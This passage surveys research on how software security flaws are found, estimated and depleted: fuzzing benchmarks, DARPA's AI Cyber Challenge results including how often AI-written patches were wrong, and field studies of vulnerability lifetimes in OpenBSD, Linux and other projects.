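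Schneier had given a different answer in *The Atlantic* a few months earlier. He thought flaws were plentiful, so American and Chinese agencies would mostly find different ones. But he added that some flaws are much easier to find than others, and that when one person finds a flaw, somebody else often finds it at about the same time. His example was Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that went unnoticed for two years until two groups discovered it independently within days of each other. He therefore also wanted the government to lean towards disclosing the flaws it found.

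Geer and Schneier disagreed about the number of flaws but gave similar advice, which makes sense if that number matters less than the overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find. All three rows of the table start with 1,000 flaws. A system with many flaws, a few of them easy to find, behaves at first like a system with few flaws, but later fixes help less. In the second row, removing a second batch of 200 flaws, made up of the last ten easy ones and another 190 hard ones, prevents only a further 12 per cent of the original finds.

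In his 2026 essay, Schneier presumed that AI systems will produce this pattern, clearing up the obvious flaws first, and that finding the subtle ones will then take a good deal of computing. Defenders can share that work by pooling what they learn. Attackers can spread the effort by using one flaw against many targets, and each flaw that remains hidden becomes more valuable to them.

### Why failures become rarer ever more slowly

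Engineers who test software for reliability had studied diminishing returns of this kind long before. If a single random test has probability E of triggering a flaw, the chance that the flaw is still undetected after t tests is e^(−Et), which falls quickly once t is larger than 1/E. If one test in 1,000 triggers a flaw, the flaw has a 37 per cent chance of remaining undetected after 1,000 tests and a 0.005 per cent chance after 10,000.

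A large system improves much more slowly. Edward Adams's 1984 review of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems showed that, after t tests, the chance of a failure on the next test is roughly k/t, where k is a constant. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, tried to explain why many flaws that each disappear exponentially should together decline so slowly.

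Part of their result follows from counting alone. Testers remove flaws as they find them, so the failure rate does not rise during testing. If the rate after t tests is E(t), it was at least that high during every earlier test, so the testers must have removed at least t × E(t) flaws. They cannot have removed more than the N₀ flaws present at the start, so the failure rate is at most N₀/t. Brady and colleagues used methods from the physics of heat to show the harder part, that in a large system the rate stays close to k/t over a wide range of t.

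A small example makes this plausible. Suppose a program has ten flaws that one test in 100 triggers, ten that one in 1,000 triggers, ten that one in 10,000 triggers, and so on. After 1,000 tests, the first ten are almost certainly gone, and the remaining flaws cause about one failure in 213 tests. After 10,000 tests, the next ten are gone, and failures occur about once in 2,130 tests. Each tenfold increase in testing removes about ten more flaws and makes failures a tenth as frequent. In this example, k is about 4.7.

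Engineers who build safety-critical systems state the result as a rule that software needs at least a million hours of testing if it has to run for a million hours between failures. Brady and colleagues call their version Murphy's law, because testing removes the smallest number of flaws consistent with the software passing the tests. The remaining flaws may appear when somebody uses the system differently.

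The rule also shows that the story of Paddy and Brian is a special case. All its bugs are equally rare, so for a very long time Brian's work hardly reduces the rate at which Paddy finds them. By contrast, in the program with ten flaws at each level, ten million hours of testing, at one test an hour, would leave Paddy about one chance in 2,000 of finding a flaw in a year. Anderson (2005) himself described a million equally rare bugs as an extreme case in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. Real systems presumably lie between these two cases, and a defender who knows only the number of flaws cannot tell where.

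Rarely tested code gives attackers an advantage in this model. Suppose that only one test in 1,000 runs a certain part of the program. Testers remove fewer of the flaws there, but users also rarely run it. Brady and colleagues found that these effects cancel, so the part contributes as much to the overall failure rate as code that runs all the time. Ordinary users are therefore no worse off, but an attacker can choose to run that part every time and meet its flaws 1,000 times as often as the testers did. Anderson observed that security failures often happen in the boring parts of a product, such as device drivers and error-handling code.

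Brady and colleagues showed that well-tested components help only up to a point, because the newest code then causes most of the failures. If a vendor keeps adding features, the supply of flaws may therefore not shrink, even when its testers do their job.

### Does openness help the attacker or the defender?

Advocates of open-source software argue that many readers will find its flaws, and their opponents reply that attackers can read it too. Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, used the k/t rule to argue that in an ideal world opening the source makes no difference to security.

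Suppose that keeping the source code secret makes every flaw λ times harder to find (estimates of λ for mature software range from 3 to 5). After t hours of testing without the code, testers have removed only as many flaws as they would have in t/λ hours with it. Someone with the code would therefore find the remaining flaws at a rate of kλ/t. Attackers do not have the code either, so they search λ times more slowly and find flaws at a rate of k/t. This is the same rate as if the code had been open all along, because secrecy slows testers and attackers by the same factor.

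A vendor could try to gain an advantage by letting its own staff test with the source code and then releasing the product without it. The attackers' rate would then be k/(λt). Anderson answers that outside testers of early releases soon outnumber the staff. Even if λ were 100, 50,000 outsiders would do as much effective testing as 500 insiders.

The result assumes that a system has enough flaws for statistics to apply, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that the vendor fixes each one as soon as someone finds it. Anderson was mainly interested in what happens when these assumptions fail. He compared his result to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue. Real auctions raise different amounts, and the theorem is useful because it helps economists look for the reasons.

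The k/t rule describes a system that has settled down, and a sudden improvement in search methods can disrupt it. Suppose a product has had a million hours of testing when a tool appears that makes everybody five times as fast. The old testing is now worth only 200,000 hours with the tool, so attackers who have it find flaws five times as often as before. Defenders need 200,000 hours with the tool to halve that rate and 800,000 to return it to its old level. The tool helps both sides equally in the long run, but a defender who gets it first can do much of this work before attackers start. AI systems that read code are tools of this kind, although nobody has a reliable figure for λ, the factor by which they speed up the search.

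Flaws can also be related. When most reported flaws were stack overflows, attackers could feed unsuitable input to one program after another, and defenders could later build compilers that blocked the whole class. Related flaws can ruin a defence too. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs attracted little attention for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the technology soon gave little protection.

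Testers differ in how much they want to succeed. Anderson thought that people paid by a vendor were often much worse at finding flaws than those who attack a product after its release. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany had no legal way to watch it, and they put a lot of effort into breaking the encryption. The number of users is a poor guide to the amount of useful testing. Windows had perhaps ten to twenty times as many users as Linux in the early 2000s, but each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year.

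The least realistic assumption was that vendors fix flaws at once. Adams found that IBM fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's group once gave a vendor nine months to fix a flaw before publication, and the vendor's departments spent all of that time arguing about which was to blame. Some defenders have reasons not to fix a flaw. An American agency that found a way into Windows 2000 could report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and use it against 500 million Europeans and Japanese. Anderson expected agencies to favour attack, because they get credit for their own successful operations and seldom learn about the foreign attacks they could have prevented.

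### Estimating what testers have not found

A defender who cannot find every flaw can estimate how many remain by planting known ones. If a developer hides 100 errors in a program, and a tester finds 70 of them along with 70 genuine ones, the tester is apparently finding about 70 per cent of all errors, so about 30 genuine errors should remain. This estimate assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, and Anderson's textbook warns that the true number remaining will almost always be higher.

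Comparing two testers' findings can also give an estimate of how many flaws remain. If one finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the second tester found 30 per cent of the first one's flaws. If that is also the second tester's success rate overall, there are about 100 flaws, and 42 of them are on neither list. Anderson tried something like this on the first edition of his own textbook and estimated that it contained three dozen errors of substance. Seven years and 25,000 copies later, he knew of sixteen. He could not tell from these numbers whether his estimate was too high or his readers had missed some errors.

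Fuzzing needs another method, because it may run millions of tests without finding any flaw. Testers borrow a formula that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. They record what each input makes the program do, for instance which parts of its code run. They then count the behaviours seen exactly once and divide by the number of tests. The result estimates the chance that the next test will show a new behaviour. If 5 behaviours appear exactly once in 10 million tests, the estimated chance is one in two million.

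This works because the next test is no different from the 10 million already run. Exactly five of those showed behaviour that no other test showed, and only their behaviour would have been new to somebody who had seen all the other tests. The next test should therefore have about a five in 10 million chance of showing new behaviour.

Marcel Böhme and others have used the formula to estimate residual risk, the chance that further testing will reveal an unseen flaw. Most new behaviours are harmless, so the estimate should be too high, as long as every new flaw comes with a new behaviour. That is not guaranteed, because a flaw can lie in code that has run a million times and appear only when a particular number is zero. The formula also assumes that all the tests come from the same source, whereas many fuzzers use earlier results to change the kind of inputs they produce.

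The estimate describes the inputs the fuzzer generates, and an attacker chooses inputs differently. Suppose a program misbehaves only when its input begins with a particular eight-byte sequence. A random input has about one chance in 18 quintillion of matching, and a fuzzer that guessed a million times a second would need more than 500,000 years on average. The Good–Turing estimate will correctly be tiny, because the fuzzer is very unlikely to find the flaw, but an attacker who reads the code can see the comparison and type the eight bytes. Even friendly testers differ in this way, as Schell noticed with his tiger teams and Anderson with ordinary software. A low estimate is therefore a reason for a defender to change the method of testing, but it is very weak evidence of how long the system would withstand an attacker.

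### Waiting for attacks instead

Searching costs money, and a defender could instead wait for attacks and fix whatever they reveal. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore modelled this choice in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009). In their model, a system has several possible points of attack. The attacker uses the cheapest one if attacking it is profitable, but the defender is unsure which one that is. After an attack, the defender can close that point, and the attacker moves on to the next cheapest until none of the remaining points is worth attacking.

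A firm can save money by waiting for attacks to reveal which weak points it needs to close. In a simplified case, suppose it has ten weak points, each costing £1,000 to close, and attackers would find only three of them profitable. Closing all ten costs £10,000. If the firm waits, it suffers three attacks. Each does £2,000 of damage, and the firm then spends £1,000 closing the point, so the total is £9,000.

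The saving is easily lost if attacks do more damage or repairs cost more. If each attack does £5,000 of damage, waiting costs £18,000. If the damage is still £2,000 but an emergency repair costs £3,000, perhaps because the firm has to rebuild something it could have designed properly at the start, waiting costs £15,000. Böhme and Moore accordingly found that waiting can be rational when the defender is unsure where attacks will come, no single attack is catastrophic, and adding a defence later costs little more than building it in.

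A firm that knew which three points attackers would use could close them for £3,000. In the first version of the example, that knowledge would therefore be worth up to £6,000, and this is a fair way to price vulnerability discovery. The search has to identify the points that attackers would use. A list of all ten would not help, because the firm could already close all ten.

When thousands of firms run the same software, an attack on one can reveal the flaw to all the others. Each firm therefore loses less by waiting and is tempted to leave the searching to others. The economist Hal Varian, whose analysis Anderson cites, showed that when a system's security depends on everyone's combined effort, self-interested people do too little.

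Waiting also works only if the defender notices the attack and works out how the attacker got in. A customer whose bank account is emptied will usually complain, but a spy who copies a file may leave no trace, and can go on using the same flaw for years while the defender sees no reason to spend anything. Brian is in this position, and even if he noticed Paddy's attack, closing the flaw afterwards would not make the informers' names secret again.

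## Experiments on finding and fixing flaws in software

Whether searching for flaws is worthwhile depends largely on how many of a system's flaws are common and how many are rare, which experiments can measure. Researchers take programs with known flaws, run a search method for a fixed time and count the flaws it finds. Most of these experiments have tested fuzzing, because it needs no human help and researchers can repeat it many times. More recent experiments test AI systems that also write patches.

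### How to test a search method fairly

A fuzzer starts from a few example inputs, called seeds, alters them at random and keeps the altered ones that make the program do something new. To show that a new fuzzer beats an old one, a researcher has to run both on the same programs, with the same seeds, for the same time, and enough times to rule out luck. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers published since 2012 and found that none had done all of this properly.

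"Evaluating Fuzz Testing" (2018) reviewed 32 fuzzing papers, then used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL, a popular fuzzer, with a newer version called AFLFast. On one program, a single run of AFL produced just over 1,200 crashing inputs and a single run of AFLFast about 800. The medians of 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so the single runs had ranked the two fuzzers in the wrong order. Nearly three fifths of the 32 papers seemed to have compared single runs.

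Short runs can also mislead. On an image converter, AFL had found no crashes after 13 hours and AFLFast had found nearly 40, but after 24 hours AFL had found 39 and AFLFast 52. The seeds, or starting files, matter even more. In the first program, AFLFast found over 1,000 crashes when it started from an empty file. When both fuzzers started from a small set of real files, AFLFast found only 24 and AFL found 23. Klees and colleagues recommended many runs of at least 24 hours each, with several kinds of seeds.

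Crashes are also a poor measure of flaws, because one flaw can crash a program in thousands of ways. AFL tries to discard duplicates by comparing which parts of the code ran, but it still reported 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs in one program. The researchers built 812 later versions of the program and checked when each input stopped causing a crash. Nine fixes accounted for nearly all of them. AFLFast had produced far more crashing inputs than AFL, but its lead in the number of flaws found was small enough to be due to chance.

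The inputs were spread very unevenly across the nine flaws, with one flaw accounting for 31,103 and another for two. Every run found the same three flaws, and no run found more than five of the other six. This is a small, direct measurement of rediscovery. Two parties who use similar tools will both find the easy flaws, but each may miss some of the rare ones the other finds.

*Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, a 2024 review, covered 150 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that many still ignored the guidelines on statistics. It also reports attempts to reproduce the claims of eight papers, which did not fully succeed.

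### Real flaws put back into current programs

Klees and colleagues had asked for a common set of test programs with known flaws. In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) built one by putting 118 real flaws that developers had already fixed back into the latest versions of seven widely used programs. Beside each flaw they added a line of code that records when a fuzzer reaches the flaw and when it triggers it. If the flaw is a possible division by zero, for example, the fuzzer reaches it when the division runs and triggers it when the divisor is zero. A triggered flaw does not always cause a crash, so Magma separately counts the flaws that the fuzzer detects.

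The 2025 version of the Magma benchmark had nine programs and 127 flaws. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Magma*, ran three fuzzers on it for 24 hours. Together the fuzzers reached 77 flaws and triggered 43. For the other 34 they reached, the faulty code ran but never under the conditions that make it fail, so the share of code a fuzzer covers is a poor guide to how many flaws are left.

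AFL++, the best of the three, triggered 40 flaws, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. Since the total was only 43, the other two added at most three, and AFL++ also triggered at least 25 of Honggfuzz's 28. Different fuzzers therefore find many of the same flaws, at least among those that a day of fuzzing can reach. A defender who had fixed everything AFL++ found would have left at most three of these flaws for an attacker using either of the others.

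The update also shows how quickly such a test becomes outdated. Of the 138 flaws in the 2021 version, 57 no longer fitted because developers had changed the surrounding code. The team reworked most of the 57 and dropped 11.

### What each further flaw costs

Marcel Böhme, whose essay makes the case for continuous discovery, had earlier measured how much a defender gains from a longer search. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, collected more than four years' worth of processor time from almost 300 programs:

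| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 from a Google test suite, each with a known flaw | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 96 hours (90 days for one) | 10 |

They wanted to know how buying more machines would affect a search for flaws. They estimated this by rescaling their existing records rather than running more machines. If a fuzzer found a flaw after 64 minutes, they assumed that 64 machines sharing all their finds would have found it after one minute.

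On this assumption, using 512 machines instead of one cut the time needed to find the known flaws in the Google suite from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute, which follows almost directly from the rescaling. The more informative result is that each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new flaws, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of extra flaws. In the Google suite, a straight line fitted to the number of extra flaws against the number of doublings accounted for more than 97 per cent of the variation. Coverage of new code followed the same pattern in most programs, but in some of the six larger ones each further doubling added less than the last.

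Each doubling of the number of inputs exposes a new band of flaws that are about half as likely to turn up as those in the previous band. If every band contains about the same number of flaws, every doubling exposes about the same number of new ones. The k/t rule for testing reliability describes the same pattern, because if the total number of flaws found grows with the logarithm of the amount of testing, t, the rate of finding them is proportional to 1/t.

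Suppose each doubling reveals two flaws, and a defender has searched for eight years and fixed everything found, while nobody has otherwise changed the program. The last two flaws took four years to find, and the next two will take eight. An attacker who starts now with the same fuzzer and as many machines will spend most of the first year searching for flaws the defender has already fixed, and will find about a third of a new flaw on average. With eight times as many machines, the attacker can match the defender's eight years of searching in one year and expect to find two new flaws. The attacker can find new flaws because the fuzzer's inputs are random, so the defender will have missed a few by chance.

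In Böhme and Falk's larger example, Google no longer finds flaws with 25,000 machines, so it switches to 2.5 million for a month, and finds and fixes five critical ones. They estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines would have at most a 15 per cent chance of finding another critical flaw in a month, and that one with 250 million would find at most five. The 15 per cent looks too low. Five flaws from a hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 per doubling, so an attacker with twice Google's machines would have about an even chance. Their broader point still holds, because the attacker would have to pay for millions of machines to get that chance.

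This gives a defender a reason to keep searching even when the search finds almost nothing. Those months of searching still raise what an attacker must spend to find a flaw, as in the case of Böhme's phone maker. But the advantage lasts only while the attacker uses the same kind of search. Practitioners who commented on the paper pointed out that a better fuzzer can cut the cost of finding a flaw by orders of magnitude. For instance, a fuzzer that is given the grammar of a file format doesn't have to guess it. The advantage also doesn't extend to new code, which has no history of testing.

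The law also depends on how much flaws vary in rarity. If they were all equally rare, as in Ross Anderson's story of Paddy and Brian, twice the machines would find nearly twice as many, and the defender's head start would help much less. Böhme and Falk's data suggest that real flaws range from common to very rare. However, they could count specific known vulnerabilities only in the 25 programs of the Google suite. For the 263 OSS-Fuzz programs, they also discarded the existing seeds, because with those seeds the fuzzer had almost nothing new to find.

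### The AI Cyber Challenge

Language models can read code and work out which input would break it, rather than guessing as fuzzers do. The largest controlled test of this was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems had about 143 hours to find and patch flaws in open-source programs without human help. Each system could use up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

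For the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 63 flaws in programs such as the network analyser Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program fail. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent. Early press reports gave lower percentages for the final because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number.

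The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of them and 11 patches for them. *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 real flaws in ten projects and 12 patches, based on the organisers' database. On either count, every team found at least one real flaw.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task is one successful submission, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's bug report or a bundle linking these. The teams spent $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on language models. The total comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, that DARPA counted as found. A single team might spend less per flaw because it would not pay for seven overlapping searches.

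To check how much the language models had contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same flaws, with 16 processor cores for up to six hours and three attempts each. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of 40 in C programs and 4 of 23 in Java programs. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers had missed. Fifteen of these were in tasks that asked the system to look for flaws in a recent code change. Others needed an input in a strict format, such as a spreadsheet, or one that was decoded before it reached the faulty code.

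The scores are a poor measure of how good the systems were at finding flaws. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80 per cent more than the runner-up, but it gained most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working. Another team lost most of its patches to a bug in the code that submitted them. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a system that reliably applied only the basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

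There were some flaws that nobody found. Two required encrypted or scrambled inputs, and the models kept making mistakes when calculating them. In a PDF library, one easily triggered flaw made the program hang so often that the search could not reach others. A defender who fixed that flaw and searched again might have found the others, which is a small argument for searching continuously.

Developers also have to deal with false reports. The organisers sent the teams 13 reports from automatic checkers, eight of them valid and five not. Among the teams that judged all 13, the best got ten right. Calling every report valid would have got eight right.

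No human testers worked on the same programs under the same limits, so the competition cannot show whether AI systems do better than people. DARPA compared its $152 figure with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a bounty pays for a real flaw that an outsider found in a finished product, usually after many unpaid attempts by others. The finalists received working builds and small programs, called harnesses, that fed inputs to the right parts of the code. A human tester often has to make these first. A fair comparison would give both sides the same software and hours, count false reports as well as true ones, and include the cost of setting up the AI system and checking its work.

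### How often automatic repairs are wrong

Although one crashing input proves that a program has a flaw, no single input can prove that a patch is right. Automatic checks usually test whether the patched program still builds, no longer crashes on that input, and passes its developers' own tests. In the final, the organisers also tested each patch against all the teams' crashing inputs, since a patch may stop one input and let another through.

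Zhang and colleagues measured how much these checks miss. They gave two AI agents the planted flaws, each with a crashing input and an error report. The agents were Claude Code, a general programming agent made by Anthropic, and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent designed for patching. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from February 2025. Two reviewers then independently read the patches that had passed every automatic check.

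| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 | 63 |
| Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | 53 | 57 |
| Flaws with a patch that reviewers accepted | 33 | 31 |
| Apparent repairs that reviewers rejected | 20 (38%) | 26 (46%) |

The agents' patches passed the automatic checks for 84 and 90 per cent of the flaws, but the agents correctly repaired only about half of the flaws. Each agent had three runs, and a flaw counted as repaired if any run produced a good patch, so the success rate for a single run would presumably be lower.

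Many of the rejected patches left the flaw open. When a program could loop forever, agents often limited the number of repetitions without correcting the mistake that caused the loop. Another patch made an XML reader stricter but left out one of the settings needed to make it safe. Other patches closed the flaw but damaged the program. One made an image decoder produce wrong colours along the edges, and another deleted a dangerous memory operation, which caused the program to slowly use up its memory. The existing tests caught none of these problems because the people who wrote them had not anticipated such changes.

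Checking the patches cost far more than generating them. Model fees were $119.53 for Claude Code and $221.69 for MultiRetrieval, while the reviewers needed two person-weeks. If this ratio is typical, cheaper patch-writing will mostly add to the backlog of patches awaiting human review, as Schneier feared. Developers who skip the review will install many bad patches and mark those flaws as fixed.

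The competing systems were more careful on the whole, and they correctly repaired 16 flaws that neither agent could. But the share of submitted patches that were correct ranged from 23.3 to 100 per cent across teams. It was 83.8 per cent for Team Atlanta and 79.2 per cent for Trail of Bits, which came second in the competition. The two lowest shares were mostly due to bursts of bad patches on one or two programs. Shellphish's patches were all correct. It filtered them strictly and fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, but it also had an easier mix of flaws to patch, so Zhang and colleagues did not credit the filtering alone.

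A longer search after patching is a sensible precaution, and Böhme and Falk's second result explains why it can take little computing. A fuzzer that has found a flaw once should find it again fairly quickly if the patch has left it open. A fuzzer cannot detect wrong colours unless somebody has specified the right ones, and verification has the same difficulty with unwritten requirements.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

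Experimenters plant flaws because they need a known total to calculate a success rate. DARPA could report that the teams found 86 per cent of the planted flaws, but nobody can calculate a percentage for the 18 or 25 real flaws they found, because nobody knows how many there were. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the teams patched about half of the real flaws, compared with 68 per cent of the planted ones. With so few cases the difference may be due to chance, but it does not suggest that planted flaws are harder to repair.

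Planted flaws can also be easier to find. LAVA-M, an older set of test programs, has 2,265 flaws, all of a single artificial type. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers made many of the flaws in Wireshark and two other programs easy for a fuzzer to find, because they wanted to test patching there. A few flaws were artificial back doors labelled with the word "flag", which an agent only had to delete. In the tasks based on a code change, the changes with a planted flaw altered at most 1,407 lines, whereas some of the changes without one altered over a million.

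Magma is a collection of real flaws that had already been found before its makers put them back into software. It therefore has none of the flaws that have escaped every search so far, which are the ones a determined attacker would most want. Its makers also confirmed some of the flaws by fuzzing, which biases the collection further towards what fuzzers can find.

The flaws in Magma come from public reports, so a language model may have been trained on the report, the faulty code and the fix, and a high score could come partly from memory. The AI Cyber Challenge's organisers avoided most of this problem by writing new flaws, but they based them on old ones, which a model may recognise. Fuzzers have no such memory, but their developers can tune them to a fixed set of programs, so Magma's makers planned to keep updating its set.

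After the final, DARPA offered the finalists $1.4 million in prizes for using their systems on important open-source software and working with its maintainers. This tested the systems on software without planted flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by the following March. The systems can therefore find flaws outside the competition, but nobody knows how many they missed.

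## Field data on whether the stock of software flaws shrinks

The total number of flaws in Windows or the Linux kernel is unknown, unlike the total in the AI Cyber Challenge, so researchers have to judge whether it is falling by looking at the flaws that people happen to report. They have disagreed about how to do this since 2004, mostly about when each flaw entered the software and how hard people were looking for it.

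### Rescorla's doubts

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla tried to measure whether looking for flaws was doing any good. He first compared the damage a flaw does depending on who finds it. When a researcher reports a flaw and the maker publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw too, and they break into machines whose owners have not installed the fix. If an attacker finds the flaw first, he and his friends do additional damage by using it secretly until somebody notices. The maker then publishes a fix, and the attacks on unpatched machines follow anyway. If the researcher keeps quiet and nobody else finds the flaw, it does no damage.

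Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected damage only if

p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

where p is the chance that an attacker will find the same flaw independently. Suppose the public cost is £10 million and the private cost £2 million. Reporting then costs £10 million, and silence costs £12 million multiplied by p, so reporting is better only if p is above 83 per cent.

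Even if others were certain to rediscover a flaw, that alone would not make reporting it worthwhile, because people prefer damage later to damage now. Economists allow for this by discounting future costs by a few per cent a year. On Rescorla's most favourable estimate of how quickly others find a flaw, a discount of 3 per cent means that secret use must add at least 12 per cent to the damage before reporting is worthwhile, and a discount of 12 per cent raises that to 52 per cent. He thought even a 12 per cent increase in damage unlikely, since heavy use of a secret flaw soon gives it away.

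Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. If the stock of flaws is very large, two people will rarely find the same one. If the stock is shrinking quickly, somebody will probably find each remaining flaw before long. Rescorla looked for a shrinking stock in ICAT, a US government index of published flaws. He took the programs with at least 20 flaws each and was left with 1,391 flaws after cleaning the data. ICAT did not record when a flaw entered a program, so he used the release date of the earliest version it listed as affected.

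Four products had enough flaws to study separately: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Reports of flaws showed no statistically significant decline in any of them. When Rescorla grouped the flaws by the year in which they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Combining all the flaws produced a downward curve, but he distrusted it because his data covered only a few years, so recent programs could not yet have any old flaws, and because people may lose interest in a program as it ages. Taken at face value, the curve implied that half the flaws disappeared in about two and a half years, but he could not rule out that the stock was not shrinking at all.

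He concluded that defenders should put somewhat less effort into finding flaws and more into responding to them, for example by patching faster. He did not extend this advice to research on new kinds of flaws or on automatic methods of finding flaws.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that flaws are found in random order. Rescorla admitted that this assumption, unlike his others, worked against the case for searching, and he defended it by saying that different researchers look at different parts of a program. When he repeated the argument on a mailing list in 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon replied that, in his long experience, the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla answered that rediscovery was an open question and had not been studied enough.

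### The reply from OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), repeated the test on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD's stock of flaws was not shrinking, those of less careful projects presumably were not either. They followed OpenBSD from version 2.3, released in May 1998, through fourteen further versions over seven and a half years.

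OpenBSD's developers keep a record of every change to the code. Ozment and Schechter used it to trace each flaw by hand to the first version that contained it, choosing the earliest possible date when in doubt. Of the 140 flaws reported in the period, 87 had been there from the start. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the dates put the reporting rate at one old flaw every 20 days at the beginning and one every 42 days at the end. It also estimated that people had found 67.6 per cent of the old flaws, which would leave about 40.

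The decline in OpenBSD was slow. Half of the old flaws that people found had gone unnoticed for at least 2.6 years, and the trend became statistically significant only towards the end of the sixth year. Rescorla had only about three years of data on FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0, too little to show a decline like OpenBSD's. He had nearly seven years of data on Windows NT and Solaris, but found no decline there that he trusted.

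Better dating does not explain the difference between the two studies. People who report a flaw often test only recent versions, so ICAT made some old flaws look new. This would exaggerate depletion, so more accurate dates should have strengthened Rescorla's case. Ozment and Schechter's rule of choosing the earliest date also worked against their result, because it could only move newer flaws into the old group, and those would tend to be found late in the study. OpenBSD therefore probably behaved differently from Windows NT.

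OpenBSD also gained about 11 million new or altered lines during the study, slightly more than it had at the start. Developers repaired 140 flaws in all, 53 of them from the later versions. If the new lines contained as many flaws per line as the model implies for the old ones, they added about 140 too, and the number of remaining flaws hardly changed. Ozment and Schechter's count of new lines is too high because it includes renamed files, so the number may have fallen a little. They could not show that newer code had fewer flaws per line.

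*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, found that OpenBSD became less vulnerable over the 22 years studied, as did Firefox between 2011 and 2020. It also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

### How long a flaw survives

Tracing flaws by hand is too slow for a large study. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) automated the tracing for eleven open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium, the code on which Google builds Chrome. They defined a flaw's lifetime as the time between the change that introduced it and the change that fixed it.

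Finding the fix for a flaw is fairly easy, but finding the change that introduced it is harder. A version-control system records the last change to each line and its date. For each fix, the program listed the earlier changes that had produced the lines the fix deleted and the lines next to those it added, then averaged the dates of those changes. In a test on 1,171 flaws whose origin was already known, this method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. An older method, which took the most recent of the candidate changes, underestimated it by 347 days. Estimates for single flaws were often off by two or three years, so the researchers reported only averages of at least 20 flaws.

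| Study | When a flaw's age starts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rescorla | Release of the earliest version listed as affected | Old flaws look new, which exaggerates depletion |
| Ozment and Schechter | Release of the first version that contains the flaw, traced by hand | Newer flaws may count as old, which hides depletion |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Estimated date of the change that introduced the flaw | Wrong by years for one flaw, good for averages |

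On average a flaw stayed in the code for 1,501 days, or about four years. The figure was about two years for Chromium and more than eight for Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The lifetimes followed an exponential curve, like radioactive decay, with half of the flaws fixed after about three years. (*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, another large study, gives a less precise figure, with half of its flaws unfixed for more than a year.)

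Flaw lifetimes help show whether the stock is shrinking, because the stock is roughly the number of flaws added each year multiplied by how long they survive. If a project gains 100 flaws a year and each survives four years, the code contains about 400 at any time. If lifetimes rise to five years and the project still gains 100 a year, it contains about 500. Over all the projects together, lifetimes rose by about 43 days a year, with clear increases in Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server and no particular trend in Firefox.

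Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that lifetimes had lengthened because projects were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them. Lifetimes can also lengthen while the number of flaws falls. If developers stopped introducing flaws, testers would find only old ones, and the average age would rise every year. A Linux developer offered this explanation in 2010, saying that new tools were uncovering old flaws faster than programmers were adding new ones. But if that were the main cause, young flaws should have become rare among those found, which would have changed the shape of the lifetime curve. Instead, the curve stretched and kept the same shape.

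More encouragingly, they also found that flaws were younger on average than the code around them, and that in Chromium the gap was widening. They suggested that some old code might be maturing, so that almost nobody finds flaws there any more. This could also happen if nobody looks there, a possibility they doubted but did not measure.

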